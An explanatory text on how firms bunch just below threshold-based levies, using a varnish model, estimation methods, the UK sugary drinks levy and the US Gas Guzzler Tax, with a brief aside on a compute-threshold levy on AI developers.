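# Bunching and product redesign in response to threshold-based levies

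## How a tax threshold changes product design

A threshold-based levy is a tax or charge that starts or changes when a measured feature of a product passes a fixed figure. Governments have set such thresholds for sugar in soft drinks, fuel economy in cars and malt in beer. Many firms respond by redesigning a product so that it falls just on the lower-tax side of the threshold. Economists call the resulting concentration of products or firms bunching. The redesign may reduce the harm that the government was concerned about, or it may change only the measured figure. The same uncertainty would apply to a levy on AI developers whose training runs pass a set amount of computation.

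Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, distinguishes two kinds of threshold, notches and kinks, by whether the level or the slope of the available choices changes abruptly at the threshold. At a notch, the total tax bill jumps by a fixed amount, so a product barely over the threshold owes the whole charge. At a kink, the tax rate changes but the total bill does not jump, so a product barely over the threshold owes almost nothing.

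### A flat levy and a sloped levy on the same product

In a hypothetical example, a maker of wood varnish chooses how much solvent to use, measured in grams per 100 millilitres. Without a tax, the most profitable level is x₀. Any other level x costs the maker k(x₀ − x)²/2 per tin, because the ingredients are more expensive or buyers like the varnish less. Because the gap is squared, a small change from x₀ costs very little, and each further step costs more than the last. A larger k makes the cost rise faster.

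Now the government charges a flat T on every tin with more than x∗ grams. A maker whose ideal recipe is already at or under the line does nothing. A maker above it has two sensible options: keep the recipe and pay T, or go down exactly to x∗ and bear the redesign cost. Stopping partway makes no sense, since the maker would spend money on redesign and still owe the whole of T, and going below the line costs more without saving any more tax. So the maker moves when

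k(x₀ − x∗)²/2 < T, which is the same as x₀ − x∗ < √(2T/k).

The bunching window is the range above the threshold x∗ in which makers save money by moving down to it, and it extends from x∗ to x∗ + √(2T/k). If the tax T is 8 cents a tin, k is 4 and the threshold is 5 grams, the window is √(16/4) = 2 grams wide, so every varnish planned between 5 and 7 grams moves to 5. A maker planning 6 grams spends 2 cents a tin to save 8. At exactly 7 grams, a maker would spend 8 cents to save 8, so either choice costs the same. A maker planning 9 grams would have to spend 32 cents, so it pays the tax and leaves its product unchanged.

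Because the window grows with the square root of the levy, quadrupling the levy only doubles the window. Even a very small levy leads manufacturers to redesign the products closest to the threshold, because those changes cost almost nothing.

If the government instead charges a rate t on each gram above the line, the maker keeps cutting until removing the next gram would cost more than the tax on it. That point is t/k grams below the ideal. The maker therefore cuts products planned up to t/k grams above the line down to the line, and cuts all higher products by t/k grams. At a rate of 8 cents a gram, t/k is also 2 grams, which makes the two levies easy to compare.

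| Planned solvent (g) | Flat levy: solvent sold | Flat levy: tax (cents) | Sloped levy: solvent sold | Sloped levy: tax (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 6.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 8 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 16 |

Both levies move the same varnishes to the threshold. The flat levy leaves no varnishes between 5 and 7 grams and doesn't affect the strongest ones, which presumably do the most damage. The sloped levy leaves no such gap and lowers the strongest varnishes too. If makers had planned 100 varnishes for each gram up to 11, the flat levy would lower 200 of them by an average of 1 gram. The sloped levy would lower those 200 by the same amount and another 400 by 2 grams each, making the total reduction five times as large.

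The flat levy also distributes the work of cutting solvent inefficiently. If each gram of solvent in a tin does 2 cents of harm, society loses on the redesign even though solvent falls, because the makers in the window spend about 2.7 cents a tin on average to remove an average of 1 gram. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013), a survey of lines in tax law, makes the same point about real notches, where the reward for crossing the line bears no relation to the good it does.

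### Measuring bunching

Real tax data do not include k, but economists can estimate it by doing the varnish calculation in reverse. Suppose an economist finds 200 more varnishes at 5 grams than expected, and estimates that without the threshold makers would have offered about 100 per gram in the range just above it. The extra 200 must then have come from a window 2 grams wide, and with T known to be 8 cents, the formula gives k = 4. The estimate of how products would have been spread without the threshold, here 100 per gram, is called the counterfactual distribution. The excess mass, here 200, is the number of products near the threshold beyond what that distribution predicts.

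Economists developed this method to study income tax. People respond to the tax by adjusting their reported income, and economists estimate an elasticity, the percentage by which income rises when the share of an extra dollar that people keep rises by one percent. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, applied the method to kinks in the US tax schedule. Only self-employed taxpayers clustered at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a cash benefit for low earners. Taxpayers also clustered at the income where tax first falls due, but at no other kink. Saez noted that a simple model of evasion could explain the clustering at the credit's first kink, since the self-employed report their own earnings.

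Notches give researchers more to measure, because they change the distribution on both sides of the threshold. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, used the records of every personal income tax filer in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. Each Pakistani tax bracket applied its own rate to a person's entire income, so the tax owed jumped at every bracket threshold. They sorted filers into bins 100 rupees wide, left out a range around each notch, fitted a polynomial to the remaining bins and extended it across the gap. This curve is the counterfactual, an estimate of the distribution without the notch. The number of filers in excess of the curve just below the threshold is the excess mass, and the shortfall just above the threshold is the missing mass. In the simplest case, the two are equal because the filers missing from above the threshold are the ones who moved below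 it.

A person earning just above an income notch could earn less and still take home more, so nobody who understood the schedule and could adjust freely would stay there. Yet about 90 percent of the wage earners in that range stayed, as did 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed. Kleven and Waseem attributed this to frictions such as the difficulty of changing hours or jobs, inattention, and ignorance of the rules. If nine in ten people who ought to move do not, the bunching in the data is a tenth of what it would be without frictions, so they scaled it up accordingly. The underlying elasticities they estimated were still small, roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for the self-employed and less for wage earners. A notch is such a strong incentive that even people who barely respond to tax rates will move below it.

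Pakistan also ran something close to a direct test of notches against kinks. From 2008, wage earners could choose between the old schedule and one with kinks, which in effect replaced each notch with kinks at other incomes. The bunching at the old notches disappeared, and the new kinks produced little, none of it statistically significant. The varnish model has no frictions, so it would not predict so large a difference. In practice, a maker slightly off a kink loses very little by staying there, so any adjustment cost is enough to make the cluster less sharp.

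People do not always know whether they face a kink or a notch. Ramadorai, Anagol and colleagues found that small South African firms seem to treat the lowest kink in their tax schedule as a notch. They also found that firms with paid tax advisers bunch more sharply, mainly because they face fewer frictions. Slemrod guesses that half of the undergraduates who start a public finance course think the kinks in the US income tax are notches, and that a quarter still think so at the end.

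### Why the size of the cluster is not enough

The backwards calculation depends on the assumed figure of 100 varnishes per gram, which no one observes because the levy has already moved the products. If the economist had assumed 50 per gram, the same 200 extra varnishes would imply a window of 4 grams and k = 1, while 200 per gram would imply a window of 1 gram and k = 16. The same cluster is therefore consistent with makers who can reformulate cheaply and with makers who can hardly reformulate at all.

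Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, proved that the size of the cluster at a kink is not enough to determine the elasticity. The size gives one equation with two unknowns, the elasticity and the distribution of tastes among those who bunch. For any positive elasticity, some smooth distribution of tastes reproduces the income data around the kink exactly. A cluster therefore proves that people respond, but researchers can't tell how much without assuming something about the distribution among those who bunch. The paper shows that Saez's method amounts to assuming that this part of the distribution is a straight line. Defenders' argument that any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough interval is circular, because the length of the interval depends on the elasticity that the researcher is trying to find.

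They then analyzed US tax returns from the 1960s, similar to those Saez had used, and assumed only that the distribution in the gap stays between its values at the two edges. When they left out $2,000 of income on either side of the kink, Saez's method gave an elasticity of 0.157, while the weaker assumption allowed anything from 0 to 0.385. When they left out $4,000, the range was 0 to 1.516, too wide to be of much use in setting a tax rate.

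The replies mostly accept the theorem and argue about which assumptions are tolerable. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, showed that a notch, unlike a kink, can identify the elasticity, because the width of the empty stretch above it shows how far people were willing to move. In the varnish market, the gap from 5 to 7 grams would give the window directly. Blomquist and colleagues had already conceded this in principle, but noted that it depends on a particular model of preferences and that real data seldom contain a clean gap. The Pakistani records support the second point. For kinks, Bertanha and colleagues limited how steeply the hidden distribution can rise or fall. For married, self-employed taxpayers around the Earned Income Tax Credit, they obtained an elasticity of at least 0.48, and a separate method that used taxpayers' personal characteristics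 gave 0.55, compared with 0.77 from the straight-line method.

Song (2024) obtains a single estimate by assuming that the counterfactual is analytic, meaning so smooth that its shape in one place determines its shape everywhere else. That is a strong assumption for a market with only a few dozen models. Goff (2022), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, estimates a range instead and, more usefully, checks the assumption behind it against a reference distribution, such as the same market before the reform or a similar one without the threshold. Across 27 published bunching papers, his assumption about the curve's shape usually held. It failed mainly where people were choosing something other than an amount of money, which is a reason for caution with products, where the variable may be grams or miles per gallon.

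Product markets have an advantage over income distributions because researchers can often look up what firms sold before the levy. A before-and-after comparison, ideally with an untaxed market alongside, is more trustworthy than a curve fitted across the range around the threshold. Even then, a well-measured cluster is a poor guide to how firms would respond to a different levy. In *Bunching at the Kink*, Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf studied a kink in US drug insurance for the elderly. They found that several models fitted the cluster of patients there but gave very different forecasts of spending under other insurance contracts.

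### Lines between kinds of product

The varnish levy depends on one number, but many tax boundaries depend on what kind of thing is being taxed. Slemrod calls the first case a quantity notch, where the bill jumps when the tax base passes a certain size. In one zone of Jerusalem in 2010, the municipal property tax was 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 for larger ones, so the bill jumped by 1,682.40 shekels at 120 square metres. Slemrod repeats a story that some residents bought two adjacent small flats and knocked down the wall between them. The second case is a characteristic notch, where a product's features determine whether it is taxed or at what rate. Many US states tax restaurant meals but exempt groceries, so they have to decide whether food from a supermarket salad bar counts as a meal or as groceries.

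Nobody designing a tax from scratch would want these jumps for their own sake. Slemrod argues that they persist largely because a separate rate for every good would be impossible to administer, and because the law has to classify new goods as they appear. A dividing line also limits disputes to the products near it, though it makes those disputes fiercer. A notch may also be more noticeable than a gradual change in tax, although Slemrod found little evidence either way.

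Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod (2017), in *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation*, analysed how tax thresholds based on product characteristics affect the range of goods on sale. They treat each good as a bundle of characteristics, such as a car's carrying capacity and style, and apply a higher tax rate to goods that exceed a threshold for one of them. Buyers who wanted less than the threshold amount don't change what they buy, and buyers with a strong taste for the taxed characteristic pay the higher rate. Those in between switch to goods exactly at the threshold, and may take more of the other characteristic to compensate. The varnish model leaves out this compensation because it has only one attribute. The omission matters because a firm that gives up some of the taxed feature will look for another way to please the same customer.

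In theory, a tax threshold nearly always drives goods just over it off the market, and it can also create products that nobody would have made otherwise. When Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, manufacturers developed a three-wheeled motorcycle with long benches at the back for up to eight passengers. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, a panel truck with glass windows instead of panels and upholstered seats in the back soon appeared on the market. US arrow makers, facing an excise on shafts of 18 inches or more, sold arrows of 17.9 inches. Gillitzer and colleagues call such goods socially inferior but privately optimal. They exist because of the tax, and buyers would prefer something else at the same production cost.

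Whether they favor notches (jumps in tax at a threshold) depends on what the tax office can administer. If it could set a separate rate for every possible good, it should never use a notch. If it can run only two rates, the best available tax almost always includes a notch, and the threshold should go where few products will cross it. Where the purpose is to curb a harm that the office can measure, they recommend taxing each unit of the harm and using a threshold only when that isn't feasible.

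### Redesign, gaming and changing category

A varnish may turn up at 5 grams after the levy because the maker changed the recipe so that each tin gives off less solvent. This is real redesign, which economists usually call reformulation when the product already exists. Or the maker may sell a 5-gram varnish with a bottle of thinner taped to the tin for the buyer to add at home. This is gaming, which improves the measured figure without a matching cut in the harm it stands for. A maker might also relabel the product as furniture oil, which the levy does not cover, and leave the solvent content unchanged. The Indonesian three-wheeler and the Chilean truck are also examples of products that move to another tax category.

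Redesign and gaming produce the same spike in products at the threshold, so distinguishing them requires a second measurement that the firm does not control. Kleven and Waseem had one for Pakistani wage earners, whose employers also reported their wages, and concluded that about two-thirds of the response was real. When a product changes category, it leaves the taxed market altogether, so the gap above the threshold is larger than the cluster below it. A researcher who studies only the taxed market may mistake this loss for a success. Pakistan also had a category threshold. The tax office treated people as wage earners, at lower rates, if less than half of their income came from self-employment, and filers clustered just below one half.

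Gaming is possible because most taxes fall on a stand-in for the real target, which is hard to measure. Slemrod calls these stand-ins surrogate tax bases. He also proposed that people most readily change the timing of a transaction, then the accounting, and last their real behaviour. If firms respond in the same order, they will game a levy on a stand-in that is only loosely tied to its target before they redesign their products.

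A levy on AI would use training compute as a stand-in for harm. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one addition or multiplication). A compute-threshold levy falls due only when training compute passes a set figure. If the charge were flat, it would create a notch, because the amount owed would jump at the threshold. A developer just above the threshold could train a smaller model, either directly or by distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The developer could also train the model less and use more inference compute, which is the compute a trained model uses each time it produces an answer. Whether any of these responses counts as redesign or as gaming depends on how closely the harm follows training compute.

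## The UK levy on sugary soft drinks

The UK's Soft Drinks Industry Levy taxes sweetened drinks according to how much sugar they contain. The government announced it in March 2016 and began charging it in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers pay nothing on a drink with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres. They originally paid 18p a litre on drinks with at least 5 grams but less than 8, and 24p a litre on drinks with 8 grams or more. The levy does not apply to pure fruit juice, to drinks that are at least three-quarters milk, or to firms that sell less than a million litres a year.

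The levy's rates in March 2026 were 19.4p and 25.9p, according to *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Brogaard and Vyas, 2026), a report for the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a London research institute. The rates have risen, but the increases only partly make up for inflation. The government froze the rates for the first seven years, and the IFS calculates that by early 2025 the higher rate was worth 18.7p in 2018 money.

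A very small cut in sugar can take a drink below the 5-gram line and remove the whole levy. At the original rates, the levy on a 330ml can with exactly 5 grams per 100 millilitres was 18p × 0.33, or 5.9p, and the levy on the same can with 4.9 grams was zero. The maker therefore saved almost 6p a can by taking out a third of a gram of sugar. The difference in the shop price could reach 7.1p, because value-added tax of 20% applies on top. Crossing the 8-gram line saved much less, at 6p a litre, or 2p a can.

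At these rates, few drinks should end up between the two thresholds. Suppose a typical sugary drink starts with 10.6 grams, and apply the cost formula from the varnish example, now in pence per litre. Cutting the sugar to just under 8 grams costs about k(2.6)²/2, or 3.4k, and saves 6p. Cutting it to just under 5 grams costs about k(5.6)²/2, or 15.7k, and saves 24p. The maker's cheapest option is to cut to just under 5 grams if k is less than about 1.46, and to keep the recipe and pay the full levy if k is more than about 1.78. Cutting to just under 8 grams is cheapest only in the narrow range between those values.

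### Where the drinks landed

Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry*, collected the sugar content of soft drinks from the websites of three large supermarkets on 85 dates between September 2015 and February 2019. They used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before an event and measures how far the later figures depart from it. Before the announcement, 51.7% of drinks in the categories the levy could apply to were above the 5-gram threshold. By February 2019 the share was 15.4%, 33.8 percentage points below the extended trend.

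Almost nothing changed in the first 50 days after the announcement. The gap from the trend had reached 19.5 points 50 days before the levy began, and it was 30.7 points 50 days after. So firms made most of the change before the levy took effect or just as it did. Supermarkets had been cutting sugar in their own brands even before the announcement, but the famous brands changed more once the levy was coming.

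The trend in this study is based on only about six months of data from before the announcement. Scarborough and colleagues ran the same analysis on juices and milk drinks, which were exempt. The share of those above 5 grams also ended up below its trend, by 7.9 points. They treat this as little evidence of any effect. But if something other than the levy was lowering the share by that much among drinks generally, the levy's own effect would be nearer 26 points, which is still half of the drinks that had been above 5 grams.

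The sugar level at which the drinks settled is better evidence that the levy caused the change, because a general trend towards less sugar would not bring them all to the same level. Brogaard and Vyas used household purchase records to calculate how many litres people took home at each sugar level.

| Sugar per 100ml | Share of litres, January 2014 to March 2018 | Share of litres, April 2018 to March 2024 |
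|---|---|---|
| Under 4.5g | 62% | 74% |
| 4.5g to 5g | 2% | 10% |
| 5g to 8g | 8% | 5% |
| Over 8g | 28% | 12% |

The half-gram band just below the lower threshold grew fivefold. The full shift was probably larger, because the earlier period includes the two years of notice before the levy, when many firms had already changed their recipes. The band between the two thresholds shrank, even though drinks that previously had more than 8 grams of sugar per 100 ml could have moved into it.

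*The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy* (Luick, Bandy and colleagues, 2024) followed individual products at Tesco, the UK's largest supermarket chain, from November 2017 to March 2020. Of 87 drinks that started with 8 grams or more of sugar per 100 ml, 39 dropped below 5 grams, 13 ended between 5 and 8 grams, and 35 stayed above 8. This is roughly what we would expect from the levy's rates. Most of the drinks in the middle band are mixers and soft drinks for adults, which tend to cost more, so a levy of 18p a litre is a smaller part of their price.

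The share of drinks above a sugar threshold can fall because firms change recipes or because they replace one drink with another. Hashem, He and MacGregor (2019), in *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages*, compared the labels of fizzy drinks in nine supermarket chains in 2014 and 2018. The average sugar content of the 83 drinks found in both years fell by 42%, from 9.1 to 5.3 grams per 100 ml, so much of the change was reformulation.

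### How much sugar the new recipes removed

Bandy, Scarborough and colleagues (2020), in *Reductions in sugar sales from soft drinks in the UK*, matched sugar content to sales for 195 brands. The sugar sold in soft drinks fell from 15.5 grams per person per day in 2015 to 10.8 in 2018, a drop of 30%, while people bought 5% more soft drink by volume. Bandy and colleagues say this does not measure the effect of the levy, because they had only four yearly figures and in those years the government was also pressing food companies to cut sugar voluntarily and running a public campaign about it.

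The UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025), which reports the results of a consultation on reform, credits the levy with cutting the sugar in the drinks it covers by an average of 47% between 2015 and 2024. This figure is a before-and-after comparison that does not account for changes that would have happened without the levy.

The government also states that 65% of the drinks above the threshold moved below it, because their share fell by 33.8 points, from 51.7% to 17.9%. It appears to have misread Scarborough's results. The 33.8 points are the gap between the actual share and the expected trend. The share itself fell by 36.3 points, to 15.4%, so the figure should be 70%. The error is small, but the government later used the 65% to forecast how firms would respond to its reform.

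In *Does a Spoonful of Sugar Levy Help the Calories Go Down?*, Dickson, Gehrsitz and Kemp (2023) tried to separate the effect of new recipes from the effect of higher prices. They used weekly sales records from about 45,000 shops and other outlets, and the sugar content of the 100 leading brands, 34 of which changed their recipes. Because these brands changed at different times, they could compare brands that had already switched with those that had not yet done so. Two months after a change, the calories people bought from a brand were just over 50% lower than they would otherwise have been, while its sales and price had hardly changed.

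Across the 100 brands, new recipes removed 5.1 billion calories a week. Higher prices on the drinks that kept their sugar removed another 1.2 billion, but people switching to drinks outside the levy added back 0.2 billion. The net cut was 6.1 billion, about 84% of it from new recipes. Nearly all the new recipes were on sale before the levy began.

AG Barr, the Scottish company that makes Irn-Bru, supplied the data and employs Kemp. It had changed its own recipes, so it had some interest in a finding that new recipes accounted for most of the effect. It gave access on the condition that the team publish no figures for single brands, which makes the result harder for outsiders to check. But studies that used other data found the same move to just below 5 grams, so the company's involvement is mainly a reason for caution about the exact share attributed to new recipes.

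A more serious reservation is that the study measures how new recipes affect calories and then attributes all of them to the levy, though manufacturers might have introduced some of them anyway. Fanta and Dr Pepper had already replaced part of their sugar with sweetener in 2013 and 2014, before the government announced the levy.

Because so many firms cut the sugar in their drinks, the levy raised £240 million in its first year, much less than the £520 million the Treasury had forecast.

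### Why Irn-Bru changed and Coca-Cola did not

Luick and colleagues recorded that the sugar in a two-litre bottle of Irn-Bru fell from 10.3 to 4.7 grams per 100 millilitres, or from 206 to 94 grams per bottle. At the original rates, the levy on a bottle of the old recipe would have been 48p, or 57.6p with value-added tax. Bottles of this size often sold for £1 in 2015, according to Dickson and colleagues, so few makers could have ignored the charge.

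The full-sugar versions of Coca-Cola and Pepsi kept their recipes, at least until January 2020, when Dickson's data end. The only other major brands to do so were the energy drinks Monster and Red Bull.

Reformulation was cheap for most firms because artificial sweeteners cost less than the sugar they replace and the industry had decades of experience with them. The main risk was that customers would dislike the taste, but on the whole they kept buying the drinks. Companies generally kept quiet about their new recipes. Shoppers could not see the change from the colour of the sugar label either, because the label on the front of a 330ml can is still red at around 5 grams per 100ml.

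The two years' notice also helped, because firms that already had a lower-sugar recipe in development could switch to it early and the others had time to solve the technical problems. The government did not confirm the rates until February 2017, which may explain part of the slow start.

Dickson and colleagues add an argument for the threshold itself. A firm that cuts its sugar alone risks losing customers to a sweeter rival, so it wants to know what its rivals will do. Under a levy on each gram of sugar, like South Africa's, it would have to guess how far each of them will go. A threshold gives everyone the same obvious target, and a large charge makes it likely that the others will aim for it too. The varnish model leaves out this advantage of a notch because each maker in it decides alone. The evidence for the advantage is indirect, because all the major brands that changed landed just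 below 5 grams but would have done so for the tax saving alone.

The same reasoning may explain why the colas kept their sugar. Coca-Cola's closest rival is Pepsi, and Monster's is Red Bull. When two brands lead a market, neither has much reason to change a famous taste while the other keeps its own. Buyers of energy drinks may also want the sugar itself. Sales of the small cans and bottles kept growing after the levy began.

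The cola companies also had less to lose by paying the levy. Both already sold sugar-free versions, which together were more popular than the originals. After the levy began, weekly sales of full-sugar cola in large bottles and multipacks fell by about 2.5 million litres, and sales of the diet versions rose by 2.1 million. Many customers put off by the higher price therefore stayed with the same company. According to Bandy and colleagues, the Coca-Cola company sold more drink in 2018 than in 2015 but 17% less sugar.

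Dickson and colleagues estimate that the price of full-sugar cola rose by 36p to 41p a litre, more than the levy of 29p including value-added tax. Some of the increase came from smaller packs. Coca-Cola, for example, replaced a 1.75-litre bottle with a 1.5-litre one in some shops. Other estimates for high-sugar drinks range from 7.5p a litre in Scarborough's study to 49p in Luick's. The cola figures are the better guide to what shoppers paid, because Dickson and colleagues weighted products by sales, while those two estimates give every product equal weight.

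Coca-Cola could make a cola with less than 5 grams of sugar at any time, and already sold two with none, but changing its flagship would have been expensive. An economist who estimated k in the cost formula from the drinks that companies reformulated would therefore learn something about recipes and taste, but little about what a company will pay to protect its best-known product.

### Whether people consumed less sugar

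Reducing a drink's sugar content is hard to dismiss as gaming the levy, because sugar per 100 millilitres is a close proxy for the harm the drink does. A can of the new Irn-Bru has less than half the sugar of the old one. Total sugar intake could still stay the same if people drank more or got their sugar from something else.

In *Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households*, Rogers, Pell and colleagues (2023) studied the soft drinks that about 22,000 households bought and took home each week between March 2014 and March 2019. The paper corrects an earlier version, since retracted, that used a wrong statistical weight. A year after the levy began, the sugar in all soft drinks purchased, including exempt ones, was 8 grams per household per week, or 2.7%, below the trend from before the levy was announced. The reduction is roughly 2 calories per person per day, compared with 18 in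 the estimate by Dickson and colleagues.

Part of this large gap arises because Rogers and colleagues left out drinks that people buy and consume away from home. Dickson and colleagues estimated that drinks for immediate consumption made up 41% of spending on soft drinks.

The assumptions about what would have happened without the levy probably matter more. In the raw data, the weekly amount of sugar that households bought in soft drinks fell 16%, from 364 grams before the announcement to 307 grams in the year after the levy began. Purchases of the most sugary drinks were already falling steeply before 2016, and Rogers and colleagues assumed they would have kept falling at the same pace, in which case most of the drop would have happened anyway. Dickson and colleagues made nearly the opposite assumption, crediting the levy with every new recipe. The true effect is likely between 2 and 18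 calories, and the studies do not narrow the range much further.

The extended trends may be unreliable. Rogers and colleagues' trend line for drinks with 5 to 8 grams of sugar per 100 ml fell below zero before the study ended, although purchases cannot be negative. The method also showed a 16% drop in bottled water purchases, which the levy is very unlikely to have caused. Rogers and colleagues suggest that people were avoiding plastic bottles after a television series about the oceans.

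The results show that bunching offset much of the fall in sugar from drinks above the threshold. Compared with the trend, each household bought 27.7 grams less sugar a week in those drinks, but 19.2 grams more in drinks below the threshold. Drinks that used to have 10 grams of sugar per 100 ml now had nearly 5, so they were no longer taxed but still contained a good deal of sugar.

Germany's experience suggests that British drinks would not have lost most of this sugar without the levy. The German government relied on voluntary industry pledges. von Philipsborn, Huizinga and colleagues (2023), in *Interim Evaluation of Germany’s Sugar Reduction Strategy for Soft Drinks*, found that the average soft drink sold in each country had 5.3 grams of sugar in 2015. By 2021 this had fallen 2% to 5.2 grams in Germany and 29% to 3.8 grams in Britain. This is only one comparison, and the sugar content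 of German drinks had barely been falling before 2015, so Germany may not show what would have happened in Britain without the levy. But shoppers' tastes seem unlikely to explain such a large difference.

People do not seem to have replaced the lost sugar with other products. Rogers and colleagues found no clear rise in purchases of sweets and chocolate, and no increase in alcohol purchases. Sugar from fruit juice and milk drinks did not rise significantly either, so there is little sign that buyers or manufacturers moved to these exempt categories.

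The evidence on health is encouraging but more limited. The government cites a study that linked the levy to a 12% relative reduction in hospital admissions to remove decayed teeth among children up to 18. The reduction was 28.6% among children under five and 5.5% among those aged five to nine. Luick and colleagues cite another study that associated the levy with less obesity among girls in their last year of primary school. Studies like these rely on the same kind of extrapolated trend, so they have the same weaknesses. The tooth decay result is more convincing because sugary drinks damage teeth directly.

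In the 2024 to 2025 school year, 10.5% of children aged four and five in England were obese, the highest figure since measurements began in 2006, apart from a peak during the pandemic. This does not show that the levy failed, because even 18 calories a day is a small amount and many other things affect children's weight.

Manufacturers replaced much of the sugar with sweeteners. Luick and colleagues found that the share of levy-eligible drinks at Tesco with at least one sweetener rose from 73% before the levy to 80% after it, though they could not tell how much sweetener each drink contained. The World Health Organization has since advised against using sweeteners to prevent diseases such as diabetes. The levy is based only on sugar content, so if sweeteners turn out to be harmful, it will have encouraged that harm. Nobody has measured any such harm, but on present evidence it seems small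 compared with the benefit of removing half the sugar from a drink.

### Lowering the line to 4.5 grams

In April 2025 the government proposed to lower the threshold from 5 grams to 4. In November it settled on 4.5 grams, starting on 1 January 2028, nine months later than it first planned. On the same day it will end the exemption for milk drinks with added sugar, such as bottled milkshakes and iced coffees, and for sweetened plant-based substitutes. Sugar that occurs naturally in milk will mostly not count.

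The lower threshold will cover many of the drinks that the original threshold led firms to cluster just below it. The government estimates that drinks with 4.5 to 4.9 grams of sugar per 100 ml make up 11% of soft drink sales. Brogaard and Vyas estimate their share at 8% of the litres households took home in 2023. They also estimate that the whole reform, including the extension to milk drinks, will bring another 12% of the market into the levy if no firm changes its recipes.

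Soft drink companies objected that the government was changing the rules after they had spent money on getting below 5 grams. They argued that most drinks between 4 and 5 grams already had as little sugar as was technically possible, and that customers would reject anything less sweet. They also wanted at least two years to change their recipes, and pointed out that they would have to pay for a new bottle-return scheme in 2027. One respondent asked why soft drinks, which account for 6.3% of the nation's sugar intake, should face a heavier tax than chocolate, cakes and biscuits.

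The government accepted part of this case, which is why it chose the smaller step and the later date. It answered the rest by citing past sugar reductions. Many firms had already cut sugar by half, and a drink with 4.9 grams needs a cut of only about 10% to reach 4.4. Some producers had also told the consultation that they would consider changing their recipes even if the threshold were 4 grams.

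The IFS expects the reform to have very little effect. Brogaard and Vyas estimate that it will cut the average person's intake by about 0.3 calories a day, or 0.6 under their most favorable assumption. For the original levy, they use Dickson and colleagues' estimate of 18 calories a day. The reform covers a smaller part of the market than the original levy did, and the drinks it affects contain much less sugar that could be removed.

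In their model, the levy reduces sugar from soft drinks most when no firm reformulates, by 2.06%. The reduction is 1.14% if 65% of the affected drinks are reformulated, as the government forecasts, and 1.43% if all of them are.

A firm can escape the levy with a tiny change. Suppose a lemonade has 4.6 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres. If the maker keeps the recipe, the price goes up and some customers switch to a diet drink with no sugar. If the maker cuts the sugar to 4.49 grams, the price doesn't change, the customers stay, and each of them avoids about a tenth of a gram per 100 millilitres. In the model, firms reformulate the drinks nearest the threshold, so when only some firms reformulate, they remove the least sugar and prevent price rises that would have reduced sugar consumption more. The model's figures depend on assumed rates of switching between drinks, which Brogaard and Vyas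 took from earlier research, and on the assumption that firms pass on the levy in full. The mechanism is plausible wherever a good substitute with none of the harm is already on sale.

The reform also leaves the rate on the most sugary drinks unchanged. As milkshakes and lemonades with 4.6 grams of sugar per 100ml become more expensive, full-sugar cola becomes cheaper by comparison, and in the model people get slightly more calories from drinks above 8 grams. The government assumed in its forecast that this would not happen. According to the IFS, raising the higher rate by about 7p a litre would have achieved the same average cut in calories and been better targeted. The quarter of households with the most sugar in their diet would have cut 0.62 calories a day, compared with 0.42 under the reform. The government had decided before the consultation not to change the higher rate or add a third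 band.

The IFS would prefer a levy without bands. A drink with 7.9 grams of sugar owes the same as one with 5, so within a band the tax per gram falls as sugar rises, and the harm from sugar is unlikely to follow that pattern. A levy that rose with every gram would give manufacturers a reason to keep cutting sugar below the threshold and would give Coca-Cola a reason to cut a little. Dickson and colleagues conclude instead that so many firms reformulated at once because the charge was large and there was a clear way to avoid it. Both can be right about different drinks. The threshold worked well for brands that had 10 grams and could get below 5, but it gives them no reason to cut further.

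Lowering the threshold is the obvious remedy, but firms that reformulated to 4.9 grams will have to pay for a second round of development and testing, which they could have avoided if the threshold had been 4.5 grams from the start. Some may also be reluctant to reformulate again because they expect another change, especially as the government first proposed 4 grams. To reassure them, the government has promised no further changes to the levy in this Parliament, which must end by the summer of 2029. The promise therefore covers at most about a year and a half after the new threshold takes effect.

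## The US Gas Guzzler Tax and the Canadian feebate

Congress passed the US Gas Guzzler Tax in 1978 to discourage inefficient cars. It took effect with the 1980 models, and the present rates date from 1991. The tax has eleven thresholds, one mile per gallon apart, so a carmaker can often reach the next one with a tiny change. By contrast, most of the drinks that moved below Britain's sugar threshold had to lose about half of their sugar.

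In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2010) studied how carmakers responded to the US Gas Guzzler Tax and to a Canadian feebate that began in 2007. They found far more cars than expected just on the side of the thresholds with the lower tax or larger rebate, and estimated that moving them there cost more than the fuel savings were worth.

### Eleven thresholds

The manufacturer or importer pays the Gas Guzzler Tax on every new passenger car rated below 22.5 miles per gallon (mpg). The US Internal Revenue Code sets the amounts.

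| Rating (mpg) | Tax per car | Saving from moving up one band |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5 or more | $0 | none |
| 21.5 to 22.4 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 20.5 to 21.4 | $1,300 | $300 |
| 19.5 to 20.4 | $1,700 | $400 |
| 18.5 to 19.4 | $2,100 | $400 |
| 17.5 to 18.4 | $2,600 | $500 |
| 16.5 to 17.4 | $3,000 | $400 |
| 15.5 to 16.4 | $3,700 | $700 |
| 14.5 to 15.4 | $4,500 | $800 |
| 13.5 to 14.4 | $5,400 | $900 |
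| 12.5 to 13.4 | $6,400 | $1,000 |
| Below 12.5 | $7,700 | $1,300 |

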